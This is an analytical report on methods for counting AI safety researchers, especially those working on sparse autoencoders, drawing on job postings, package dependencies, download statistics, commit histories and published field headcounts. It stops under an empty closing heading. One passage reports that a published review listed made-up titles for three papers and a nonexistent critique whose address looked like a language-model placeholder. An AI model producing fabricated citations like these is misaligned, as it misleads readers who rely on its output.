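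Safety researchers could copy CSET's written rule and hand labelling, but they lack the data for the last step, which multiplies a share of postings by a number of employees to get a headcount. CSET bought access to about 485 million US postings and a large set of worker profiles from the data company Lightcast, which sorts both by detailed occupation. No such dataset has an occupation called "interpretability researcher", and the AI companies have not published the size of their interpretability teams.

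### One posting, several hires or none

Some postings stay up while the employer hires now and then. In an April 2024 copy of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company planned to hire "a few people in the next 2-3 months" and then slow down. The job was first posted in early July, which must have been July 2023 because the text cites work from May 2023. The two or three months may have ended long before April. Anthropic was still advertising the role in June 2026. One vacancy is almost certainly too low a count for three years of advertising, but the copies don't show the right number.

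The older advertisement for managers was a single posting for two people. An investor's job site still displayed it in December 2025, marked "Posted 6+ months ago". A month later, the company's own page, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, stated that the team had no open manager positions. Anyone counting both pages would have recorded two postings, although there may have been no vacancy.

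Reposts also inflate the count. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) appeared on a job site on 22 July for offices in the United States, and a posting with the same title followed for London the next day. On 14 August another site carried the American version with different wording. These look like three records of a single hiring round.

Żurek kept expressions of interest in the sample and couldn't check for reposts or multiple hires, but doubted that they made much difference. That is reasonable for the share of postings that call for a skill, since evenly spread duplicates don't change the share, but they would still skew a count of hires.

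Many hires are made without a job posting. Żurek expects senior and leadership jobs to be heavily under-represented on the board, and 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want very experienced people but may not advertise for them. Shah expected no further public hiring round at Google DeepMind in 2025, although the team planned to keep hiring from the applications it already had. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers believed that Anthropic had recruited independent SAE researchers the fund had supported. If so, Anthropic could have approached them directly.

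### Dating a change of direction

Job postings are most useful for dating when an employer began or stopped seeking people for a research line. This requires only the wording and date of each posting, not the number of hires. To date the start, an analyst can compare the last copy of a posting that lacks a phrase describing the research line with the first copy that includes it.

"Deep alignment" was not among the 15 areas in Google DeepMind's February 2025 advertisement, but it was one of five hiring priorities in July 2026. The company probably began recruiting for it between those dates, and more archived copies could narrow the range. Farquhar and Shah confirm that the area is relatively new for the team. They also describe stress testing as new, but the 2025 list already included "Alignment Stress Testing", which meant looking for weak assumptions in alignment plans. The team may have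 used an old label for new work, so an area's description needs checking as well as its name.

Broad labels in job postings can completely hide a change in research direction. Google DeepMind sought interpretability researchers in both February 2025 and July 2026, although the team cut back its SAE research in between. The 2025 description of an applied interpretability job is more informative. It dates from about a month before Smith and colleagues announced the cutback, and it mentions probing and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, but not SAEs. This fits a team that was already changing direction, though the job also involved adapting techniques from mechanistic interpretability, which could have included SAEs.

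The end of a posting is weaker evidence than the start, because an employer may remove an advertisement after filling the job. Start dates tend to be late, so the first posting to mention a method gives only the latest date by which work on it is likely to have begun. Anthropic published its work on splitting neurons into features in October 2023, at least six months before it added creating and analysing features to the duties in its advertisement for interpretability scientists. That duty is in the 2026 version but not the 2024 one.

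## Software dependencies and code repositories

Programmers usually list the software their programs need by name, and these lists are public for open-source projects. A few packages are used mainly in one research line, so searching for projects that use them can find people who never received a grant, joined a fellowship or wrote a paper. These searches are much less useful for estimating how long those people worked.

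### How a dependency graph works

Most AI safety research code is written in the programming language Python. Researchers usually keep it on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, which are folders with a full history of their changes. People who write reusable packages also upload them to the Python Package Index (PyPI), and others install them from there with a program called pip. A project's manifest is a file that lists its dependencies, the packages the project needs.

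Suppose project A needs SAELens, the library for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and SAELens in turn needs TransformerLens, the general tool for examining language models. A dependency graph has an arrow for each need:

A → SAELens → TransformerLens

Following the arrows forwards from A shows what A depends on. Following them backwards from SAELens shows its dependents, the projects that depend on it, including A. A backward search from TransformerLens also reaches A, even if A's programmers have never used TransformerLens themselves.

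Indirect dependencies outnumber direct ones. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reports that PyPI had 718,750 usable packages in February 2026, with about 2.07 million dependencies between them, or just under three per package. *PyPitfall* (2025) gives a similar average of 2.6 direct dependencies, but 129.6 indirect ones, counting repeats. A count of indirect dependents would therefore mostly include people who don't know they use the package, so only direct dependents are worth tracing.

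GitHub builds its own dependency graph from the manifests in its repositories. According to GitHub's *About the dependency graph*, the graph lists a package's dependents only if they are public, and administrators can turn it off for their repositories.

### How closely a package is tied to a method

A list of dependents is only as precise about method as the package itself. The table compares four packages that AI safety researchers use.

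| Package | Purpose | What a direct dependent probably works on |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Training and analysing SAEs | SAEs |
| TransformerLens | Examining the internal activity of language models | Mechanistic interpretability, by any method |
| nnsight | Reading and changing the internal activity of models | Interpretability or model editing, by any method |
| Inspect | Running tests on AI models | Evaluations, control or almost any other work that tests models |

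Of these libraries, only SAELens can identify SAE work without further reading. TransformerLens is too general. Its documentation lists research done with the library, including a method for reading a model's provisional predictions at its middle layers. Nora Belrose and Logan Smith co-wrote the paper on that method, and both also appear in grant records connected with SAEs. Counting every TransformerLens user as an SAE researcher would count the time they spent on that method as SAE work.

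nnsight, which comes from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, has the same problem. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is broader still, and its dependents say almost nothing about method.

A list of SAELens dependents doesn't distinguish people who develop SAEs from people who only load pretrained ones, because the dependency manifest is the same in both cases.

### From a package to people and dates

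A search for projects that use SAELens starts with the Dependents page of its GitHub repository. GitHub's *Exploring the dependencies of a repository* warns that the totals are approximate and may not match the projects listed, so counting the rows of a saved list is better. A text search for the line of code that loads SAELens can then find projects without a dependency manifest, which are common because people often install packages by hand.

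Some tools also try to infer a missing manifest from the code. *Less is More?* (2023) tested three of them, and the best produced a working setup for 65% of projects. A search for SAELens should succeed more often, because finding one named package is much easier than reconstructing everything a project needs.

The next step is to remove forks. A fork is a copy of a repository that someone makes to change it, and it includes the original's whole history. SAELens had 196 forks in November 2025, according to the GitHub page of Decode Research, the group that maintains it. One fork, still called *SAE Lens*, has the same introduction as the original, and including it would count the original's contributors twice. Some people upload a copy as a new repository, which GitHub doesn't label as a fork, but two repositories that begin with the same commit (a saved change) almost certainly share an origin.

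Course exercises are harder to recognise. The documentation for *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) links to tutorials on loading and training SAEs, and learners may save their completed copies on GitHub. One workable rule is to exclude a repository if it contains only tutorial material and all its activity falls within a week or two. This rule will sometimes exclude the start of a real project, so the number of exclusions should appear beside the result.

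Each commit in the remaining repositories has a date and an author's name and email address. One person may use several names and addresses, and automated accounts also make commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) faced this problem in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a census of more than 180 million repositories. They relied on a system that links about 38 million author entries by shared email names or distinctive personal names, and they removed forks before counting. For SAEs, the list of commit authors is short enough to check by hand against bylines, fellowship pages and grants.

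Package accounts can help with the matching. A PyPI account that maintains SAELens has 11 packages, including one for steering models and one for parsing sentences. The account links work that might otherwise appear to come from different people, and it shows that its owner doesn't spend all their programming time on SAEs.

The last step is to record each person's first and last commit to SAE code. These dates give a span of time but don't show how much of it the person spent working. Someone with one commit in January and another in November may have worked for two weekends or for most of a year.

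### The few builders of SAELens

SAELens began when Joseph Bloom changed the plan for a small Manifund grant, which was originally for studying models trained to act in simple grid worlds. In a progress report, he wrote that this work had gone more slowly than expected. He asked his two main funders and Neel Nanda whether he could switch to SAEs, and they agreed. By the time of the report, he had spent two months on SAEs and had built his own training library on top of several open-source ones.

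Bloom spent the first three months of the grant on grid worlds, and he also worked on how language models represent spelling before he switched to SAEs. Counting all six funded months as SAE work would therefore at least double the true figure. Neither the grant record nor the later software shows when he switched.

Bloom then released a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and the code for training them. The package reached PyPI in about April 2024, judging by *sae-lens*, a June 2024 entry in the Ecosyste.ms package index. Counting his effort only from the first release would miss the months he spent building the package. By then he had received another six-month grant, from Lightspeed, which may have paid for some of the later work.

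Other people joined the project, and the records differ on how many maintain the package. In December 2025, the project's GitHub page, *SAE Lens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), listed four maintainers and 58 contributors. Package indexes have listed one or two maintainers, probably because they count only the accounts that can upload new versions.

The work also passed from one person to another. Bloom now leads research on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. On the Manifund page for *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a funder explains that Curt Tigges, the main member with a research background, had decided to leave. The funder had asked David Chanin to apply and funded the full request. Such a departure matters when so few people build the tool, and a list of past contributors would not show it.

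If all four maintainers had worked full time from April 2024 to December 2025, they would have spent 4 × 20 = 80 person-months, or 6.7 person-years. This is a rough ceiling, and the real figure is surely lower because they had other work. If the other 54 contributors spent an average of one week each, they would add about 12 person-months. The one-week average is a guess, and many contributors to open-source software make only one small correction.

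People who use SAELens should be counted separately from those who build it. Users spend their time on their own experiments, so multiplying the builders' hours by the number of users would not measure the users' effort. The time of someone who does both, as Bloom did, has to be divided between the two counts.

### What downloads measure

Downloads seem to be a quick way to count those users. The table below gives figures for SAELens from three package indexes: Ecosyste.ms (the June 2024 entry and a later one, *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*), Snyk (*sae-lens*) and DepScope (*sae-lens*, 2026). Dependent packages are other published packages that require SAELens, and stars are GitHub users' bookmarks.

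| Date read | Index | Downloads | Dependent packages | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Ecosyste.ms | 2,577 in a month | 2 | 53 |
| December 2024 | Snyk | Not given | Not given | 484 |
| April 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | 16,800 in a month | 2 | 313 |
| 1 May 2026 | DepScope | 18,241 in a week | Not given | Not given |

The drop from 484 stars to 313 almost certainly comes from an out-of-date entry, since SAELens had about 1,000 stars by November 2025. The number of dependent packages stayed at two because few researchers publish an experiment as a package. Their projects would appear, if at all, in GitHub's list of dependent repositories.

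SAELens was downloaded 18,241 times a week in spring 2026, or about 79,000 times a month, nearly five times as often as a year earlier. But its number of contributors rose only from 50 in December 2024 to 58 in December 2025, and Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in March 2025 amid doubts about SAEs. The rise in downloads is therefore poor evidence of a fivefold increase in research effort.

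PyPI doesn't display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Pip keeps a copy of each package it downloads, so reinstalling on the same computer may add nothing to the count. Automated systems inflate the count. A researcher who runs 100 experiments, each on a new cloud server, can generate 100 downloads, while ten colleagues who share one installation generate one.

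Mirrors, which are complete copies of PyPI that companies and universities keep for their own use, add downloads that no researcher requested. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* explains that mirrors fetch every new version, so their downloads jump on release days. piwheels' *sae-lens* lists four full releases of SAELens between 14 and 18 July 2025.

Mirrors can account for much of a small package's download count. In *PyPI in the face*, Estève reports that a new package, skore, had about 2,200 downloads in March 2025. One mirroring program made 771 of them, more than the two main installers combined. The same number of mirror downloads would be 1% of SAELens's recent monthly total. Even if frequent releases made that number several times higher, mirrors alone would not explain SAELens's growth.

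Cloud servers are a more likely explanation. Estève found that more than half of the downloads of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, came from Amazon's version of Linux, which suggests cloud use. Only 10% to 15% were labeled as automated builds, so filtering those out would leave most cloud activity in the total. Scikit-learn had roughly 100 million downloads a month and 1.2 million visitors to its website.

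Measuring a trend in downloads requires taking every month's count from the same source with the same filter. PyPI Stats excludes downloads by known mirrors but keeps data for only 180 days, which is too short to study the rise of sparse autoencoders. The full download records are in a public Google database, where analysts can filter by date and installer.

The download counts for the two interpretability libraries also overlap, because SAELens requires TransformerLens and installing it on a new computer adds one to each count. DepScope's *transformer-lens* showed 19,350 weekly downloads in early May 2026, compared with 18,241 for SAELens. Adding these figures together could count nearly every SAELens installation twice.

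Subtracting the dependent package's downloads from TransformerLens's leaves 1,109 a week, but this may not accurately count downloads by people who wanted TransformerLens for something else. Scikit-learn requires joblib, so joblib should have at least as many downloads. But in Estève's data for May 2025, joblib had 87 million and scikit-learn had 102 million, so the same subtraction would give minus 15 million. Estève suggested several possible causes but could not confirm any of them.

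### Code that leaves no link

The largest gap for SAEs is company code, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much of the early work in private repositories.

Dependency graphs and download counts can also miss public projects. The SAE library saev, for instance, descends from a copy of a copy of Bloom's code, so it doesn't need the SAELens package, and a dependency graph shows no link between them. Its PyPI page also tells users to clone the repository, which doesn't add to PyPI's download count. Such undercounting may be common. In April 2025 another SAE library, dictionary-learning, had 253 stars but only 194 downloads in a month.

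Many researchers write their own code, and some never publish it. *Best practices in software citation* (2026) reports that 17.3% of papers in the PLOS journals shared code in 2025, online or in a supplement, while another 30.2% produced code but did not share it. Almost two thirds of the papers that produced code have no public code to search. PLOS publishes mostly biology and medicine, and machine-learning researchers probably share more of their code.

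Most published research code has no dependents. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) found that only 2,025 of 18,247 scientific repositories (11%) had another project that depended on them. A new SAE design that nobody reuses will have contributors but no dependents, so it has to be found by its title or description.

Mockus also found that his program had treated names that differed only in capitalization as different repositories, which silently dropped 8,115 of the 18,247. Correcting this raised the number with known dependents by 74%. The same mistake would be easy to make with SAELens, which has at least three spellings (SAELens, SAE Lens and sae-lens).

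Dependency lists also contain false entries. *PyCG* (2021) analysed 76 projects that listed the package Paramiko and found that 12 of them (16%) never used it, though this is a small sample for one package. It started with 1,097 projects, but only 322 could be downloaded because some had become private or disappeared. Checking whether each SAELens dependent calls the library would remove this error and take little effort.

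Automated searches of papers for a package's name are a poor way to fill the gaps. *Don't mention it* (Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2024) examines samples from two large datasets of software names that programs had extracted from papers. In the samples, 54% of the supposed mentions from one dataset and 23% from the other weren't software. The second dataset had links to code for 20.5% of the mentions sampled, but 65.4% of those links led to the wrong software, so only about 7% of the sampled mentions would have led to the right code.

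These were mostly biomedical papers, with many ambiguous software names. "SAELens" is distinctive, so the share of false matches should be much lower. Missing mentions are the bigger worry, since a researcher can use a library without naming it in the paper. Mockus tested his links between papers and software against 65 manually checked cases, and his data contained none of them.

### Why commits don't convert to hours

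Software engineers have tried to turn commits into working time. *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software from Activity in Version Control* (2022) sets a threshold θ, the number of commits that marks a full-time developer over a period of n months. A person with a commits then receives

effort = n × min(a/θ, 1) person-months

Anyone above the threshold counts as full time, and anyone below it counts as a proportional fraction of full time. The cap prevents one very active person from counting as several.

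Suppose two people contribute to an SAE library over six months, with θ set at 60. Ana works full time on a new way of training SAEs. Most of her experiments fail, and she makes 30 commits. Ben spends two weeks correcting the documentation, one small change at a time, and also makes 30. The formula credits each of them with three person-months, although Ana worked six and Ben worked half of one.

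The estimated total of 6 person-months happens to be close to the 6.5 actually worked. With one contributor like Ana and ten like Ben, the formula would give 33 person-months when the true figure was 11. Projects like SAELens, with a few maintainers and dozens of occasional contributors, are prone to this error.

Commit counts are a worse measure of effort in research than in ordinary software development, because reading papers, waiting for a model to train and discussing a puzzling result leave no commits. The counts also depend on working habits, since some teams commit every small step and others squash weeks of work into one commit before publishing it. A commit is good evidence that its author did something on a given date, and a repository with no commits for a year was probably inactive, but neither is a measure of hours worked.

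### Code written by AI

AI has further weakened the connection between commits and human work. In September 2025, Dario Amodei said that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code at Anthropic (*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, 2026). At Google, the share of new code generated by AI rose from just over a quarter in late 2024 to 75% in 2026 (*Vibe Coding*, 2026). If Ben now asks an AI agent to correct the documentation, his 30 commits may take him an afternoon, but the formula will still count them as three months of work.

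AI agents' commits are difficult to remove because many have no reliable label. In data up to autumn 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits under the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Even that total is a minimum, because accepting an agent's request to change code often erases the agent's name. In another dataset, OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 such requests but left traces in only 843 commits.

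A correct label wouldn't show how much time the person spent either. They may have approved the agent's work in a minute or spent a day checking it. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Agents have improved greatly since, so the result says little about current speeds, but it shows that a larger share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean fewer human hours.

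AI agents can also use software libraries. Nous Research's *SAELens* is a set of instructions that its Hermes agent loads to install and run the SAELens library, so some downloads may involve hardly any human effort. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* argues that people who get help from an AI have less reason to contact a project directly. Downloads could then rise while human users ask fewer questions and report fewer bugs.

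The effect of coding agents on an SAE count depends on the cut-off date. Claude Code's commits begin in March 2025, so most of the work that preceded the doubts about SAEs came before agents of this kind. Programmers were already using AI, which wrote roughly 30% of new Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024, but those who adopted it made only about 3.6% more code contributions per quarter. Commits from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a rough record of human activity, while a rise in commits during 2026 could come from the same number of people working the same hours.

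## Field-wide headcounts of technical safety researchers

Grant lists, fellowship pages and code repositories identify individual researchers, but each misses many of them. Multiplying the total number of technical safety researchers in the field by the share who work on one method gives a top-down estimate that doesn't require names. Its accuracy depends on both the total and the share. Stephen McAleese has published the most detailed totals, one in 2022 and one in 2025. Arb Research's review of the field has the broadest set of figures for separate methods.

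### How McAleese counts researchers

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese listed every organisation he could find that does technical safety research, guessed how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had, and added up the guesses. He also recorded when each organisation was founded and whether it had closed, and assigned it a single research category. He listed people who work on policy or advocacy separately.

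He based each guess on the organisation's team page, on LinkedIn, and on its publications and the people associated with them. He calls the final number "an intuitive guess". Some guessing is unavoidable because a team page may not show who works part time or does no research.

McAleese's total rose from about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in September 2025, when there were 67 active organisations. Without the three closed organisations, the published table lists only 66, but their FTEs do add up to 604. A curve fitted to data from 2010 to 2025 gives annual growth of 21% in FTEs and 24% in organisations.

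Six organisations account for more than a third of the 604 FTEs: the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the research group METR (31), Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each), and Goodfire, an interpretability company (29). Of the 66 organisations, 38 have five FTEs or fewer.

With this many separate guesses, random errors largely cancel out. Suppose each guess is typically off by half, in either direction and independently of the others. If s is an organisation's listed size, the typical error in the total is:

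0.5 × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆₆²) ≈ 54 FTEs

That is only 9% of 604, although the figure for any single organisation could still be badly wrong. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so missing people and unclear definitions threaten the total more than poor guesses do.

### Figures that readers disputed

One reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs short research events and fellowships, was listed twice in the table, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese called it a mistake and removed the duplicate, and the table now has a single entry of 30. The total of 604 includes this correction, but the total of 645 printed under the table does not.

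Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Raising the entry to 40 adds less than 2% to the field's total. Those ten people could be a much larger share of a headcount for sparse autoencoder (SAE) work, because Google DeepMind did a lot of it.

A third reader was surprised by how few researchers the table lists for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that this approach leaves out staff who only sometimes work on safety, and that there could be many of them.

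The figure of 15 for OpenAI looks especially low, since about 25 people were still on its Superalignment team when the company closed the team in 2024. McAleese's table lists 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has no entry for xAI, while Olson reportedly counted about 373 safety staff at the four companies. Replacing his 85 with her 373 would raise the field's total by nearly half, from 604 to 892. The higher total isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows which jobs Olson counted, but it shows that the definition of a safety researcher at four companies can change the total more than any other correction.

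Universities pose a similar problem. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had in effect counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many researchers do safety work without calling it that. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a self-described language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and who would not be counted in the table at all.

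The total is also somewhat too high, because not everyone at a safety organisation does research. The table lists 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train or host other researchers. Even removing all 48 would lower the total by only 8%.

The 2025 table leaves out almost all independent researchers. It has no group for them and only a couple of entries for individuals, so someone living on a stipend, as Logan Smith did, would not appear. The 2022 count covered them better, with a group of about 80 independents, academics outside the listed organisations and trainees. McAleese at first counted some people in that group twice, because several leading authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, also worked at organisations on his list. He then looked up each recent author individually. The 2025 table also has no entry for most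 people who pass through fellowships, and 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish one in 2026 alone.

### Why the early totals went up

One reader compared the two counts and found that McAleese had raised his figures for past years. For 2016, the older dataset had fewer than 50 technical researchers and the newer one has more than 100. The reader suggested that each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the 2025 count must also be too low, and the true total is perhaps 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200.

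McAleese offered two other explanations. He had included more organisations in 2025, and he had changed how he estimated their past sizes. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started very small and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he used each organisation's present size for every year since it was founded, so his estimate for Google DeepMind is 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010, when it was founded, to 2025.

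The table below applies both rules to the 2025 list. Under steady growth, each organisation starts with one person and adds the same number of people every year until it reaches its listed size in 2025, or in 2024 if it closed then.

| Year | Present size in every year | Steady growth from one person | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, as one reader remembers it |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | Fewer than 50 in the older dataset |
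| 2022 | 386 | 158 | About 300 in McAleese's count that year |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |
| Average annual growth, 2016 to 2025 | 21% | 38% | |

Both columns use the same organisations and end at the same total. The present-size rule overstates headcounts in the early years, so the field seems to have grown more slowly than it did. McAleese accepted that his 2015 figure was too high for this reason.

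Steady growth fits 2015 and 2016 well but gives only about half of what McAleese counted at the time for 2022. As he pointed out, some organisations grow quickly and then level off. Anthropic, for example, would have had only 11 safety researchers in 2022 under steady growth. The real growth rate is probably between the two columns.

The table also weakens the reader's argument about missing people. Under the steady-growth rule, the longer 2025 list gives 34 researchers for 2016, no more than the older dataset had. The change of rule is therefore enough to explain the upward revision for that year, without any newly discovered organisations.

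But the 2022 list did miss some organisations. It had about 20, while 39 of those on the 2025 list already existed in 2022. Some of the additions are university groups whose members may have been among the 80 or so people counted without an organisation, so the share of researchers missed in 2022 may be smaller than the share of organisations missed. An undercount of about half in 2025 is still plausible, but the evidence about company staff supports it better than the revisions do.

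### Growth since 2022 and the missing count for 2026

McAleese compared the 2025 total with a prediction from his older model, which had the number of technical researchers growing by 28% a year. The model predicted 484 for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he found. That looks like unexpectedly fast growth, but the model's starting point was also too low. Working back from 484 at 28% a year gives about 230 researchers in 2022, well below the 300 he had counted. Starting from 300 would have given:

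300 × 1.28³ ≈ 629

This figure is within 5% of the later count. The close match is partly luck, since the two counts covered different organisations and only the earlier one had a category for independent researchers.

No one appears to have published a count of the field for 2026. A review of hiring in AI safety from that spring named a reliable one among the information it most wanted to see. Extending the 2025 total at 21% a year to December 2026, about 1.2 years later, gives:

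604 × 1.21^1.2 ≈ 760

The table shows how far this figure depends on the growth rate.

| Basis for the growth rate | Annual growth | FTEs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, present sizes, 2022 to 2025 | 16% | 720 |
| McAleese's fitted curve | 21% | 760 |
| McAleese's two counts, about 300 and then 604 | 26% | 800 |
| 2025 list, steady growth, 2016 to 2025 | 38% | 890 |

All four results are projections, and they carry over every omission in the 604 figure. They also ignore changes at particular organisations. Timaeus, for example, has eight FTEs in the 2025 table but has since merged into Resolution. An actual count for 2026 would require going through the team pages again.

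McAleese has made this kind of projection. In 2024 Vaipan, a forum user, asked whether anyone had updated the well-known figure of 400 people, which covered both technical and policy work. McAleese answered by assuming 28% annual growth, which gives about 580 people after a year and a half. He said the true number could be much higher because he suspected that safety research was growing faster in universities than in the newer organisations he had listed. He later updated his answer with the 2025 count.

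Arb Research's *Methodology* page also puts the field's growth at around 20% a year but gives no source. The figure may well come from McAleese's work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The same page reports that the review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. These counts are a poor measure of the field's growth. The field didn't grow by more than 160% between 2024 and 2025, and the reviewers explain that they "looked harder".

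### Who counts as working on AI safety

McAleese's figure of 604 covers only technical research. His separate list adds 500 FTEs at 49 organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. It is even less clear who belongs in this second group. The list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks McAleese had in mind and that the rest studied other questions about AI, including its ethics.

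The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours has estimated the size of a different group, people working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A 2023 LessWrong post reproduces its estimate of about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them, or 300, did technical research, which matches McAleese's figure for 2022. The estimate is of people, although 80,000 Hours would ideally have estimated FTEs. It also estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, which would bring the total to 1,200.

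The count is much larger when the work is defined more broadly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include the risk of a small group using AI to seize power, so many of these people may not do technical research.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similar answer for misalignment alone, the risk that AI systems pursue goals people don't want. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, he was fairly confident that the number was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". His figure is several times McAleese's 604, even though misalignment is narrower than AI risk as a whole. He may have been counting support staff, policy staff or people who spend part of their time on the problem. 80,000 Hours has also commissioned newer estimates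 from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions), but Todd said they had not been published.

| Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| People working directly on AI existential risk, 2023 | About 400 |
| The same, plus complementary roles | About 1,200 |
| Technical staff at safety organisations, 2025 | 604 FTEs |
| The same, plus policy and advocacy | About 1,100 FTEs |
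| People focused on the most important challenges from AI | A few thousand |

Growth over time explains some of these differences, but the definition alone can double or triple the total for the same year. This especially matters in a top-down estimate, because the total and the share have to describe the same group. If 10% of technical researchers work on some method, a total of 604 technical researchers gives an estimate of about 60. Applying the same share to a total of 3,000 gives 300, a large overcount, because the extra 2,400 people are mainly in policy, advocacy and support roles.

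### FTE ranges for separate research lines

McAleese's table has one category per organisation, so it can't show how many people work on a particular method. The Arb Research review is organised by research line and gives an FTE figure for more than 60 of its roughly 70 agendas. The table below shows a selection.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
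| Iterative alignment | Adjust models' behaviour through training | Over 500 "in some sense" | No single total |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the computations inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into features, with SAEs and related methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find patterns in activations that match ideas such as deception | 50–100 | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple interpretability tools to safety problems | 30–60 | 3 |
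| Causal abstractions | Match a network to a simpler model of cause and effect | 10–30 | 3 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and their goals | 3 | 6 |

The 2025 review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The reviewers collected papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum. Together with other people's reading lists, this gave them about 3,300 candidate links. A language model removed some irrelevant ones and suggested an agenda for each of the others. The reviewers then went through the rest by hand and kept 700 to 800. They asked ten friends in the field to read the draft and 50 specialists to check the parts they knew best.

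The reviewers searched for papers carefully, but the published description doesn't explain how they arrived at the FTE figures. They can't have used a fixed rate per paper, since sparse coding has more outputs than reverse engineering but half the FTEs. The estimates for very small agendas are probably the most reliable, because the reviewers could count people. For example, the learning-theoretic agenda has an estimate of three FTEs and lists three names, including Vanessa Kosoy.

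The ranges aren't strict limits either. The estimate for control, which means using untrustworthy models safely, starts at five FTEs. But McAleese puts Redwood Research alone at ten under control, and the review also links control to the UK AI Security Institute and three large companies. Either McAleese's figure is too high or the bottom of the range is too low.

Some errors got through the checks. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own safety research, found that the review listed made-up titles for three of the company's papers, although the links were correct. The review also listed a critique alongside them that didn't exist, with a web address that looked like a placeholder written by a language model. The reviewers corrected the titles. These errors don't directly affect the FTE figures, but two hours per entry leaves little time for checking.

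The figure of 50 to 100 FTEs for sparse coding also covers work beyond sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including transcoders, other ways of splitting activations into parts, and studies that apply features to images or to models' reasoning. Only about half of the agenda's 44 outputs mention SAEs in their titles. Some of the others use SAEs anyway, so halving the range would be too crude, but counting all 50 to 100 FTEs as SAE work would probably overstate the effort.

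### Why the ranges can't be added up

The review lists some people, such as Alex Cloud, and some papers under several agendas because research can fit more than one. For example, a paper that uses features to study how training changed a model appears under both sparse coding and "model diffing", which means comparing two versions of a model.

Adding up the agendas' FTE ranges risks counting the same person more than once. Neel Nanda is named under five agendas: lie detectors, model diffing, pragmatic interpretability, other interpretability, and monitoring concepts. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is also named under five. Pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. Adding these two ranges gives 60 to 120, although they may largely describe the same people.

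The estimates may overlap, because some names appear under more than one agenda and there is no sign that the reviewers divided those people's time between agendas.

The names are also only a sample. Nora Belrose, who co-wrote at least five of the papers listed under sparse coding, is not among the nine people named there. Counting each distinct name once would remove the duplicates but still miss many researchers.

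Excluding iterative alignment, the low ends of the ranges add up to about 1,140 FTEs, nearly twice the 604 that McAleese counted in the same year. The high ends add up to at least 2,870, since three of the agendas are listed only as "100+".

Adding the low ends of the ranges should normally give too small a total, because it's unlikely that every agenda is at the bottom of its range at once. Yet the total is almost twice McAleese's. One likely reason is duplication, and another is that the review includes papers by academics whose universities are not on his list. The review also covers a year of research, while McAleese estimated the size of each organisation at one time. A student who published one safety paper in January and then changed subject could therefore be in the review but not in his table.

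Including iterative alignment would make the mismatch worse, raising the review's low total to about 1,640. The 500 or more FTEs in iterative alignment are mostly company staff, but McAleese counted only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for all kinds of safety research, so most of the 500 can't be among his 604.

The gap is even wider for interpretability. The review lists 14 interpretability agendas, with ranges that total 384 to 934 FTEs. In McAleese's table, the organisations in the interpretability category have 122. Part of the difference arises because he assigns each organisation to a single category. He counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, although the company has many other safety teams, and none of Google DeepMind's 30, although it has a well-known interpretability team.

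### Which estimates a headcount can support

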